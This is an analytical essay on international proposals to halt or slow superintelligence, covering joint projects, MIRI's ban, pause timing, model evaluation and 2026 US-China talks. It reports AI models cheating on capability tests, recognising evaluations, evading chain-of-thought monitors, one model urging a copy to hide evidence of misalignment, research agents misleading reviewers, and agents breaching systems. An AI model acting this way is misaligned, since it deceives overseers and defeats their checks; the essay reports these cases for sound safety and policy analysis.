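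Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, used the same name in 2024 for a much more ambitious plan. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, he calls for companies and countries to merge their frontier work into one civilian project. The partners would first develop highly secure chips and data centers, and then work together on safety. After that they would scale AI well beyond human intelligence and distribute weaker versions of it around the world. They could join gradually. One company might commit 1% of its computing power, a second might match it, and the first might then raise its share to 3%, so that no one risks much on the others' good faith. The plan starts out rather like CERN and could end up like MAGIC, though Brundage leaves open whether competing with the project would be illegal.

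Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, prefers Intelsat as a model because AGI is likely to be mainly a commercial technology. Its paper *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* treats Intelsat as proof that many states can build something of commercial and strategic importance together. But Intelsat's monopoly eroded as it faced competition from national satellite systems in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and fiber-optic cables in the 1990s, and its members privatized it in 2001. Forethought wants its proposed project to have a monopoly on developing AGI for at least a short time, which would have to cover the most dangerous years.

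The nine founding members would be the countries of the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four countries essential for making chips (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Forethought leaves out Taiwan, another essential chipmaker, to make it easier for China to join later. The project would hire one or more existing companies to do the development.

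The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other eight founders would together hold 15%. Compliant countries would receive 10%, and other members could buy the remaining 23%. Votes would be proportional to equity and most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model or limiting the goals it is trained to have, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders, so any four of the smaller founders could block one.

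This limits American power, but perhaps less than it appears to. Forethought does not list pausing development among the major decisions, although members would have to agree on the scaling policy by a two-thirds majority. Companies could buy equity but not vote with it. If they bought the whole 23% and those votes were not counted, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 67.5% of the vote. It would then meet the two-thirds vote requirement by itself, and only the rule about founders would restrain it.

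Forethought says the series containing this proposal is closer to work in progress than its usual publications, and it favors an international project only tentatively. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also proposes an American-led partnership of allies, alongside domestic regulation and two international bodies modeled on those for nuclear weapons.

### The case for building together

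Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, name three dangers of racing: a rival may win, the race may lead to war, and humanity may lose control of the AI. If every serious contender joined a single project, no rival could overtake it and there would be no foreign project to bomb. Its staff would also have no competitive reason to cut corners on safety. Unlike a ban, the project could still deliver the medicines and economic growth that people hope advanced AI will bring.

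A share of these benefits may also be easier for a government to accept than giving them up. In the example of two rivals given earlier, catastrophe counts as −100 for each, winning the race as +20 and losing it as −20. Suppose a joint project would be worth +10 to each rival if it went well. If it ends in catastrophe with probability *p*, its average value to each is

10 × (1 − *p*) − 100 × *p* = 10 − 110*p*

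At a 10% risk, the project is worth −1, much better than racing (−10) but slightly worse than a ban (0). If cooperation cuts the risk to 5%, the project is worth +4.5 and beats a ban. The two are equal at a risk of about 9%. For someone who agrees with the book and puts *p* close to 100%, joining the project would mean taking part in an almost certain disaster.

The share also makes cheating less attractive. Under a ban, everyone else has stopped, so a state that secretly builds superintelligence alone at a 10% risk has no competitor and gets +8 instead of 0. If it belongs to a joint project with a 5% risk, it gives up 4.5 to get at most 8, and it has to beat a project with more chips and researchers. If its chances of winning were only even, it would get −10.

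How far a joint project would end the race depends on who joins. Forethought's consortium would end it among members but not necessarily with China, which could join only as a non-founding member. Forethought concedes that a project led by the United Nations would be more likely to include China, but considers it less feasible and more prone to deadlock in the Security Council. Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, and they warn the United States against provoking it. An American-led consortium might provoke China by training models far larger than anyone else's.

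### Whether a joint project could align superintelligence

MIRI's case against racing applies to joint projects too. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher, who helped write the MIRI agreement, says superintelligence threatens people everywhere, no matter where it is built. Involving more countries would not in itself help researchers align it faster. Pooling the best safety researchers might help somewhat, as Brundage argues, because today the best security engineer and the best safety engineer may work for different companies, neither of which has the most capable model. But if no researcher knows an alignment method that works, bringing them together does not by itself produce one.

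Advocates reply that a joint project could go slowly or stop. Brundage thinks that a large lead would give its staff "breathing space" that no company has today, but he admits that outsiders would limit how long they could wait. That time depends on the size of the lead. Forethought suggests training runs perhaps 3 or 10 times larger than would otherwise happen. Epoch AI estimates that the computing used in training has grown about 4.2× a year since 2018 and that better algorithms have added 2.8×, or about 12× a year together. If outsiders keep up growth by a factor of *g* a year, a run that is *k* times larger gives a lead of log *k* ÷ log *g* years.

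| Size of the project's run | Lead if outsiders' chips and algorithms both improve | Lead if only their algorithms improve |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times larger | 5 months | 13 months |
| 10 times larger | 11 months | 27 months |

The second column shows the leads members might achieve if they also cut outsiders off from new chips. These figures are rough, and theft would shorten the leads, but they fit Forethought's hope of being able to pause for a few months at a time while AI is improving itself. If alignment takes decades, as MIRI fears it might, a few months will not be enough. The project would also reach the dangerous period sooner, because it gets its lead by training larger models earlier. Forethought accepts this drawback in exchange for being able to stop and start.

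MAGIC has no such time limit, as long as the worldwide moratorium holds. Its members could wait thirty years for a breakthrough without anyone overtaking them. But the moratorium would need much the same inspections and chip controls as the MIRI agreement, so this reply to MIRI depends on something like MIRI's ban also working.

Combining MAGIC with a moratorium would have one advantage over a ban alone, because MAGIC's staff could approach the hardest alignment problems in small steps instead of practicing only on models at about the present level. Every step carries some risk, though, and an institution whose purpose is to build advanced AI would be under pressure to call its models safe. Brundage suggests asking experts and the public how much risk to accept, such as whether reaching the next level of capability would justify a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. That is a good question,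 but nobody can estimate the risk from an untested model nearly that precisely. He adds that the staff and data centers could switch to useful applications during a pause, which might make it easier to stop.

### Power, leaks and slow diplomacy

One of Forethought's main hesitations about a joint project is that whoever controls the world's only advanced AI might control the world. Still, it thinks several countries would restrain one another better than an American project would restrain itself. In its plan, half of the data centers would be outside the United States, and the leaders of all the founding countries would have access to switches that can shut the data centers down. If the technology allows it, each founder would hold an encrypted part of every model's weights, and six of the nine founders would have to agree to unlock them.

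These safeguards would make a takeover harder but probably not impossible. Half of the data centers would be in the United States, so the switches would have to work before American officials could disable them. *AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence* proposes a related arrangement in which an international body holds most frontier computing power, while states have collective off-switches and, in extreme cases, may intervene alone. This uses deterrence to keep the joint project in check. It might well stop a tyrant, but it also lets a state threaten to wreck the project merely because it dislikes a decision.

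Brundage would keep the capabilities in one project but spread the power to make decisions about them. The most serious decisions would need approval from more of the people affected, and randomly chosen citizens might make some of them. He worries that a company or country with a secret project could otherwise use its vote to slow the joint one while its own caught up.

Adding members raises the risk of leaks because more people know the secrets. For example, Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that MAGIC's safety researchers might find a way to get the same capability from a smaller and better understood model. If this method leaked, someone could apply it to the largest existing models and make them far more capable. Hausenloy and colleagues would therefore vet all research before sharing it, even with member countries. Brundage would divide the secrets among teams so that one defector could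 take only part of them, but he fears that too much secrecy would make it impossible for outsiders to trust the project.

Historical examples of secrecy are not very encouraging. Hausenloy and colleagues note that the American military kept the nature of the Manhattan Project secret from 1942 to 1946, although about 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. But Soviet spies at Los Alamos passed on the design of the bomb. Intelsat shared all its technical information with members, according to a comment on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*. The comment suggests that an AGI project could share less, and that countries with a stake in it would have less reason to build their own frontier models. Companies leak too, and they may need government help to stop states from stealing model weights, according to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025). This is an argument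 for involving governments in some form.

Diplomacy may also be too slow. Seifert, in *All sounds good except when you look*, finds that CERN took almost four and a half years to get from a speech in December 1949 to the last ratification. That is longer than the period from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to the end of 2026, and CERN had only twelve founding states and posed no threat to anyone. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, reports that many scholars think it inappropriate to copy any single existing institution, and that some expect several overlapping ones instead. Forethought proposes beginning with a small group under an interim treaty, which members would replace with a permanent arrangement within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. This would be quicker, but the permanent rules might come only after AGI had made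 some members far more powerful than the rest.

In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have owned or inspected all work on nuclear fission, but the Soviet Union refused. Brundage grants that his plan resembles it and might fail too. He still sees reason for hope because AI began in companies rather than armies and its supply chain is much narrower. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. Relying on one supplier would make a joint project easier to enforce, but not necessarily easier to agree on, since a country that fears dependence on that supply chain has a reason to build its own.

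### Plans that put the ban first

MAGIC's moratorium starts at 10²⁴ FLOP, the same limit that Scher and colleagues chose for the MIRI agreement two years later. They also want a single, cautious project under worldwide monitoring before governments lift the ban. MAGIC would start building at once, while the MIRI agreement might not allow it for decades, so the disagreement is largely about timing. *Taking control* (2023) presents MAGIC and a worldwide cap on computing as two parts of one policy, because the cap would let researchers study powerful AI without being drawn into a race.

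Miotti, who co-wrote MAGIC, also drafted a treaty for the cap. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) sets two limits. Above 10²¹ FLOP, developers would have to show that they follow safety rules, and above 10²⁴ FLOP, states would prohibit AI systems altogether. States would also have to ban AGI and superintelligence, regardless of how much computing they used. They would review the upper limit at least once a year, because dangerous AI is expected to need less computing as algorithms improve.

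The draft is stricter than MIRI's in one way, because it prohibits possessing and using systems above the limit as well as developing them. People would therefore have to give up AI they already use, which the MIRI agreement would let them keep.

The joint project would come later, as states would only promise to negotiate in good faith over an agency that would enforce the treaty, research how to control powerful AI, and adjust the limits. The agency could lift the moratorium if it had "compelling evidence" that it could build and deploy superintelligence safely. The treaty therefore includes a condition for ending the ban, which MIRI's draft does not. But the agency would be judging its own research, and a favorable verdict would let it build superintelligence, so a separate body should probably make that decision.

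ControlAI, which Miotti founded, spread the same sequence over a longer period in *A Narrow Path* (2024). The plan has three phases:

1. *Safety.* Countries immediately adopt laws and institutions that keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years.
2. *Stability.* International institutions keep these controls from collapsing because of rivalry between states or secret projects.
3. *Flourishing.* Researchers develop a science of intelligence, including ways to measure it, and use it to build powerful AI that stays under human control.

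The plan combines a joint laboratory, called GUARD, with a ban on competing projects. Its first phase, a 20-year halt, is the hardest to sustain by limiting computing alone. If the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, it falls by a factor of about 3.5 billion in 20 years. Training a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would then take a single H100 about half a minute. The trend can't be relied on to continue for that long, but even a much slower one would make a fixed limit ineffective well before the 20 years ended. The halt would therefore have to restrict research as well, as MIRI's proposed halt does.

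Miotti seems to have changed his mind about part of this. His 2023 treaty included a powerful agency, but in 2026 he rejected a global regulator.

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, combines a ban with a joint project by sorting AI according to risk. Low-risk AI would need no international rules, and higher-risk AI would need a license. Only a joint international laboratory could develop very high-risk AI, and nobody could develop AI that poses an extreme risk to humanity until sufficient safety measures existed. The laboratory could therefore start work without being allowed to build superintelligence. However, someone would have to judge whether a model would pose a very high or an extreme risk before the laboratory trained it, and nobody can yet do this reliably.

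## When to stop and for how long

CIGI's plan, if-then commitments and Amodei's safety thresholds all work only if someone can judge how dangerous a model is in time to act. MIRI would stop before anyone has to make that judgment. Tests from 2026 give some evidence on whether danger would become visible in time. People who want some kind of stop also disagree about whether a pause would do more good now or later, when the danger is close.

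### Measuring what a model can do

METR usually expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on its standard set of software tasks. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The result depended mostly on how METR counted the cheating.

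| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The top of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR considers none of the three figures robust, and the last is far beyond what its tasks can reliably measure. METR had a better estimate for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

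METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research. It relied on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is reasonable for a model that resembles earlier ones, but the trend doesn't help in assessing a model that departs from it, which is when a test is most valuable.

The trouble with Sol is partly a shortage of long tasks, which METR could fix by writing more. Cheating is harder to fix because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly. Counting the attempt as a failure may therefore understate the model's ability, while counting it as a success may overstate it.

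### Measuring what a model would do

A model's intentions are harder to test than its abilities, because a model that recognizes a test can behave well until it ends. In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could tell around half the time that it was being tested. According to Rodriguez, the testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

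How much this matters depends on which tests a model recognizes. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, and a dangerous model misbehaves in every test it fails to recognize. If it recognizes half of all tests, one clean result lowers the chance of danger from 10% to about 5%. Ten clean results lower it to about 0.01%, if recognizing one test doesn't make the model more likely to recognize the next. But if it always recognizes the same kinds of test, repeating those tests adds no evidence of safety, and evaluators may not know which kinds they are.

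Evaluators can also read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, but this too has become less reliable. OpenAI's model card for Astra reports "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought [CoT] monitorability compared to previous models", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Rodriguez adds that Astra wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it someone was reading.

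OpenAI gives reasons not to overstate the problem. Astra evaded the monitors mostly when testers told it to, and OpenAI found no sign that it hid reasoning in ordinary text. The company infers that evasion is mostly a risk on tasks that need little reasoning. It also found Astra less likely than Sol to break security and safety rules overall, though this is less reassuring if Astra knew it was in a test.

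The boundary between easy and hard tasks could move. Astra uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly so that the model can do more computation before writing anything. Safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying and extending the design until people could not follow a model's reasoning at all.

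METR found Sol's bad behavior somewhat reassuring. Sol cheated and concealed misbehavior fairly openly, and OpenAI's monitoring caught it, which suggests the company would also catch something worse. METR says it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to hide it. In one incident at OpenAI, a model had already tried to get another copy to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR thinks outsiders cannot settle the matter with ordinary pre-release tests and would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

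### Warnings that came before release

Some warnings did come in time. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI paused much of its work on the model because it might be capable of hacking. It then moved work into more secure environments, starting with safety and alignment so that they could resume first.

Hacking is relatively easy to test, because a model either breaks into a system or it doesn't. The Astra case is good evidence that companies can catch dangerous skills like this before release, but it is weaker evidence about superintelligence, which might escape before anyone could test it.

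In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk from automated AI research was low. METR (2026), an outside reviewer, replied in May that the argument was inadequate because it relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence and overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely. By October METR had concluded that such a speedup was happening.

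The reviewers were late to see how much AI progress had accelerated. METR's team had not expected a substantial speedup, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted that progress in 2026 would be only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast as before. Based on released models alone, one could still argue that the pace had not changed. The acceleration became clear when METR included unreleased models, three of which had finished training between July and October, as The Indian Express reports.

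METR puts the overall speedup at about two, but thinks it could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic's index of test scores, which METR used, might exaggerate the gain because it measures tasks that are easy to check, and progress in the comparison period might have been unusually slow.

Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on its report, thinks the company already has (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). If she is right, Anthropic noticed at about the time it crossed the threshold, which is better than missing it but leaves no buffer.

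Other governments and companies could not have checked the warning for themselves. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the redactions in METR's report by saying that the details would give others "a roadmap" for going faster. That is a fair reason for secrecy, but it also means that companies may be reluctant to share evidence strong enough to justify a worldwide halt.

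### The case for a later, shorter pause

Companies and governments will probably tolerate only a limited amount of delay, so it makes sense to pause when a pause would do the most good. One argument for pausing later is that researchers would have better models to study. Amodei gave this reason for seeing little sense in a pause in 2023. Another is that more capable AI could do much of the alignment research itself, so each month of a late pause would achieve more.

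Cotra's analysis gives a rough idea of how much more. She starts from METR's finding that AI is roughly doubling Anthropic's overall rate of progress, which comes from both computing power and better methods. If AI speeds up only the methods, they have to improve more than twice as fast for the total to double. By Anthropic's estimates for 2018 to 2024, computing grew 4.2× a year, and better methods (during and after training) together added 8.4×. Methods would then have to improve faster than before by a factor of

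2 + log 4.2 ÷ log 8.4 ≈ 2.7

This is within Cotra's range of 2.5 to 3. She assumes that researchers' labor and computing for experiments matter equally, so progress in methods rises with the square root of labor. A speedup of 2.7 therefore takes about seven times (2.7²) as much labor. Cotra allows for uncertainty with a range of 4 to 9, then raises her guess to about 10 because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff say they are about 12 times as productive, though METR treats these polls as very weak evidence.

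If alignment research worked the same way, the value of a late pause would depend on how much AI had added to researchers' labor by then. A late pause also might never happen, if nobody notices the danger or rivals refuse to stop. The table compares a six-month pause now with a six-month pause later.

| Growth in labor from AI by the later date | Six months then would achieve as much as | The later pause is worth more if its chance of happening is above |
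|---|---|---|
| 2× | 8.5 months now | 71% |
| 4× | 12 months now | 50% |
| 10× | 19 months now | 32% |

These figures make a late pause look attractive as long as it is reasonably likely to happen, but they cover only research. If the late pause never happens, people lose some months of study and also face the dangerous model unprepared. The figures are also based on the assumption that AI helps with alignment as much as with making models more capable, which is doubtful because alignment results are harder to check.

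### Slowing down now in order to stop later

Paul Christiano, who co-invented a standard method for training chatbots and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, thinks the ability to stop later depends on slowing down now. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at "something like a coin flip" if developers build AI as fast and easily as they can, though he stresses that any such number is a subjective opinion (Christiano 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). Christiano also thinks there is about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year on the current course, according to Zvi Mowshowitz (2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*).

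Christiano's main worry about a late pause is theft. If a company trains a very powerful model and delays using it for safety reasons, a rival could steal the model or the methods behind it. The company would then be in a close race with someone who may be less careful, and waiting would become too risky. He also doubts that today's methods of assessing risk would reveal the danger in time. He would pause work on better algorithms at the frontier until security and alignment are ready.

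His argument is strong because much of the work he wants does not require more capable models. Engineers can already protect data centers, and governments can already practice inspecting them. But researchers cannot study how a near-superhuman model deceives people until such a model exists. An early slowdown is therefore most useful for security and verification, and a late pause is most useful for the parts of alignment that researchers cannot study yet. The early work also makes the late pause more likely to succeed.

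Mowshowitz thinks no one can protect a model from a determined state once it runs in several companies' data centers around the world, but that a model kept inside one company has at least some chance. If he is right, a company that plans to pause late should still pause before it releases the model widely.

Christiano also expects that large parts of AI development will soon be extremely hard for people to follow, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). People would then have to rely on AI to review other AI, so the pause most useful for research might come when they were least able to tell how it was going.

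Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. METR saw no evidence of major obstacles over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* says nobody knows whether recursive self-improvement would stall for lack of computing power or "go vertical". A plan that needs several months' notice depends on progress being slow enough to provide it.

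Some people would slow development for many years instead of choosing a single moment to stop. Rodriguez and Cox introduce an interview about "Plan A", under which the United States and China would agree to slow down while keeping the process reversible. Even under this plan, only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s. People who call for a slowdown may therefore have much faster change in mind than MIRI, which would hold AI near its present level for decades if necessary.

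### The jump when a pause ends

A pause on training could end with a sudden jump in capability. Factories keep making chips and researchers keep finding better algorithms, so the first training run after the pause can use all of these advances at once. The table shows how much effective compute (computing adjusted for better algorithms) could increase if computing for training grows 4.2× a year and better algorithms add 2.8×, as in Anthropic's estimates.

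| What continues during the pause | After six months | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and algorithms | 3.4× | 12× | 138× |
| Chips only | 2.0× | 4.2× | 18× |
| Algorithms only | 1.7× | 2.8× | 7.8× |
| Neither | 1× | 1× | 1× |

If companies would otherwise have trained a new generation every six months, a two-year pause in the top row would skip the three generations in between. Evaluators would lose the chance to learn from those models while failures were still survivable. The figures are probably too high, because companies would buy fewer chips if they could not train models on them.

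Governments can limit the jump in AI capabilities when a ban ends by stopping more than training. Christiano's pause on algorithms would remove much of it, although chips would still accumulate. MIRI's agreement restricts research on AI methods and better chips, but factories could keep making existing chips, so the stock would grow during a long ban. Governments could also raise the limits in small steps when the ban ends, which is easier if only one project is allowed to train large models.

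None of this helps much if the ban collapses. Each state would expect the others to use their chips at once and would have strong reason to do the same. A long ban could then end in a larger jump in AI capabilities than a short one, unless governments had also slowed chip production. During a short, late pause, AI systems that can do alignment research can probably also find ways to make models more capable. Companies would have to stop them from doing so, or these ideas would accumulate much faster than they do today.

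### Whether AI can do the alignment research

MIRI argues that nobody can pick the last safe moment to stop, and this objection also applies to a late pause. Its researchers also doubt that AI could do the alignment research. An AI too weak to be dangerous may be unable to solve the problem, and people may be unable to tell whether a more capable one is doing the work honestly.

The best evidence on this so far comes from a study that Anthropic published in August 2026. In Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten known faults in small open models, including deception, flattery and a tendency to seek power. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours:

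1. An agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, then wrote a short paper proposing a new way to train the model.
2. A separate copy of Claude checked the agent's code for forbidden shortcuts, such as using test data or copying a stronger model.
3. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
4. An evaluator scored the result on three to five tests of the fault and checked that the model had not become much less capable.

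For each test, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the new method had closed. If a model went from 0.4 to 0.7, where 1 is perfect, the method closed half the gap. They combined the results with a geometric mean, so a method that closed 90% of the gap on two tests and none of it on the third scored zero. This kept agents from specializing in one test.

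The agents made progress on all ten faults. Their best methods also improved the models' scores on tests the agents had never seen, and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In the seven cases where experienced safety researchers suggested fixes, the agents' best method beat the best human idea after about six hours on average. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for the humans.

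The comparison with people is less impressive than it looks because the 28 human researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts for each fault. Giving agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results, which is better evidence that they need little guidance on problems like these. The agents also cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person.

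The fixes may have had side effects too. All ten models became worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The capability check allowed this because it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

In a smaller experiment in the same study, a weaker model aligned a stronger one, which is closer to the situation that matters for superintelligence. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. This data brought the model's score on simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehavior to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

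But the two models were only two points apart on Epoch AI's capabilities index, less than two months' progress at the rate Ivanov found for the best open models. The early version had also received some training related to alignment. Sonnet was trying to improve the same kind of score the researchers used to judge it. The researchers sensibly rejected methods that made the model better at noticing tests, but this works only if they can detect when the model knows it is being tested.

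The study shows that AI can already fix alignment failures that people know how to measure, but not that it can find the failures that would matter in a superintelligence. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some of these may be too new or too rare to have a test, so the agents would have no measure to improve on. They also think harder failures might appear only during days of work, so alignment could improve more slowly than capability. In that case, the table of early and late pauses overstates how much AI would help.

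Trust is a problem even on the easy tasks. The researchers caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent simply reran the same model to get a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the model reviewing its plan. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating. The rate is low, but these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and Opus 4.8 was checking copies of itself. Anthropic has also found that teams of AI agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than agents working alone, and a late pause would presumably rely on large teams.

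There is less evidence about whether models have the judgment that open-ended research requires. Mowshowitz reports that when testers remove a shortcut from TASTE, an Anthropic benchmark of taste in safety research, scores have been falling over time, in some cases to below chance. He suggests that the models may simply disagree with Anthropic about what good research is. Even that would be a problem for anyone who wants to delegate the work, because people would have to decide whose judgment was better.

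The founder of Resolution, a new research nonprofit, told Tom Reed of the 80,000 Hours Podcast that the companies' plans for controlling superintelligence could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that they will. He expects a "phase shift" as models pass human intelligence. If he is right, success with today's AI helpers is weak evidence about what will happen after the shift.

### Which findings would favor waiting, and which stopping now

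Waiting would be more reasonable if evaluators had correctly forecast models' abilities several times before companies trained them, including for a model that broke with the trend. Researchers could also train hidden abilities or goals into a model and see whether another team found them, even when the model detected that it was being tested. It would help if automated researchers fixed failures for which they had no benchmark, and if the fixes lasted through further training and worked in much more capable models. A company would also have to show that a skilled team with a state's resources could not steal its models' weights.

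The case for stopping now would be stronger if models kept gaining dangerous abilities that evaluators noticed only afterward, or if chains of thought became even harder to monitor. It would also be stronger if AI research sped up again before companies had secured their models, or if fixes that worked in tests failed in real use. Several results from 2026 already support this case, especially METR's failure to measure Sol and its late discovery of how fast Anthropic was moving. They are a good reason not to rely on a test to decide when to stop.

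They are a much weaker reason to stop for decades. To justify a halt that long, researchers would need to find that alignment methods keep failing as models improve, even with plenty of time and AI help, or that nobody can tell from weaker models whether a method would work on a superintelligence. If alignment turned out to be easier, governments could end the halt much sooner.

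## Whether governments would agree and what critics prefer

Even if the reasons for stopping are good, governments have to be willing to act on them, and what they would have to do differs greatly from one proposal to another.

| Proposal | Governments that have to act | What they would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| If-then commitments | None | Nothing, since companies make the promises |
| Pacing by law | One, the United States | Pass a law that slows its own companies |
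| Deterrence | The United States and China, separately | Spy on each other's projects and make believable threats of sabotage |
| Joint project | A small group at first, in most designs | Share control of the most powerful systems |
| MIRI's ban | The United States and China, then nearly everyone else | Halt large training runs, admit inspectors and restrict research |

MIRI's ban and joint projects like MAGIC that depend on a worldwide moratorium are the most demanding proposals. Neither the ban nor a law on pacing can achieve much without the United States, whose government opposed most restrictions on AI in late 2026.

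### What Trump has said about restricting AI

The Trump administration now calls AI in general "super intelligence", or "SI", as Frudd (2026) notes in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*. An official who talks about SI may therefore mean any AI, and a government "dialogue on SI" may have nothing to do with preventing AI that is smarter than people.

Trump's remarks in November 2026 are hard to reconcile. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, according to the US government's international broadcaster, VOA. After the summit, he told Fox News that he and Xi Jinping both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value".

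MIRI's agreement would probably fail to win over either a US president who dislikes "globalist" rules or investors in AI companies. It would give an international agency power over American companies and wipe out much of the value of trillion-dollar companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. The United States would have a veto, so a majority of other countries could not overrule it. That might reassure the president, but it would not prevent investors' losses.

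Trump also told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". Yudkowsky and Soares agree with him that the technology is decisive, but they think nobody would win. A president who expects a winner has a strong reason to race. No American official quoted here has accepted that the winner would die too. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States "must stay ahead" because its own frontier models are the best defense against dangerous Chinese ones. He blamed Chinese models for every AI-based attack, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, as VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports.

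The Trump administration has preferred voluntary promises. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports that major AI companies signed an accord with the White House in September that calls for internal and external reviews. Trump, who has called warnings about AI a "hoax", said the executives had signed a "constitution" to police themselves, according to *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (The Pulse of NH). Like an if-then commitment, the accord relies on companies to restrain themselves.

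This is discouraging for supporters of an American law, but it is weaker evidence against a treaty. Pointer reports that Trump rejects more regulation because he wants to keep America's edge over China. Unlike a law that slowed only American companies, a treaty that stopped both countries would preserve that edge, at least for a while, though it would also take away America's chance to win.

In October, Pointer reported that none of the AI measures proposed in Congress was likely to advance soon. But Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wrote in November that Congress should pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, and that this "can't wait until 2027".

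### What the United States and China have agreed

After a summit in late September, the US and China agreed to keep talking about AI and to set up a channel to warn each other of dangerous incidents. By 11 November, Bessent had said the dialogue had begun. He expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

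A warning channel between the United States and China would be hard to set up. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then need to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. He thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent that gets into websites or other systems in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a higher threshold, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The United States might have had several incidents to report in 2026 under Triolo's threshold, but perhaps none under Chan's.

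Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed to keep people involved in any military decisions AI makes, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". This goes further than Joe Biden's 2024 agreement with Xi, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. The 2024 agreement was the first time China had made such a statement, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024).

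But VOA points out that the new understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks. The leaders did issue a written declaration with Vladimir Putin that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). Xi's aim for AI, as reported by China's news agency Xinhua, was vaguer than the one Bessent described. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua as saying Xi had told Trump that the two countries should work together to ensure that AI "remains under human control".

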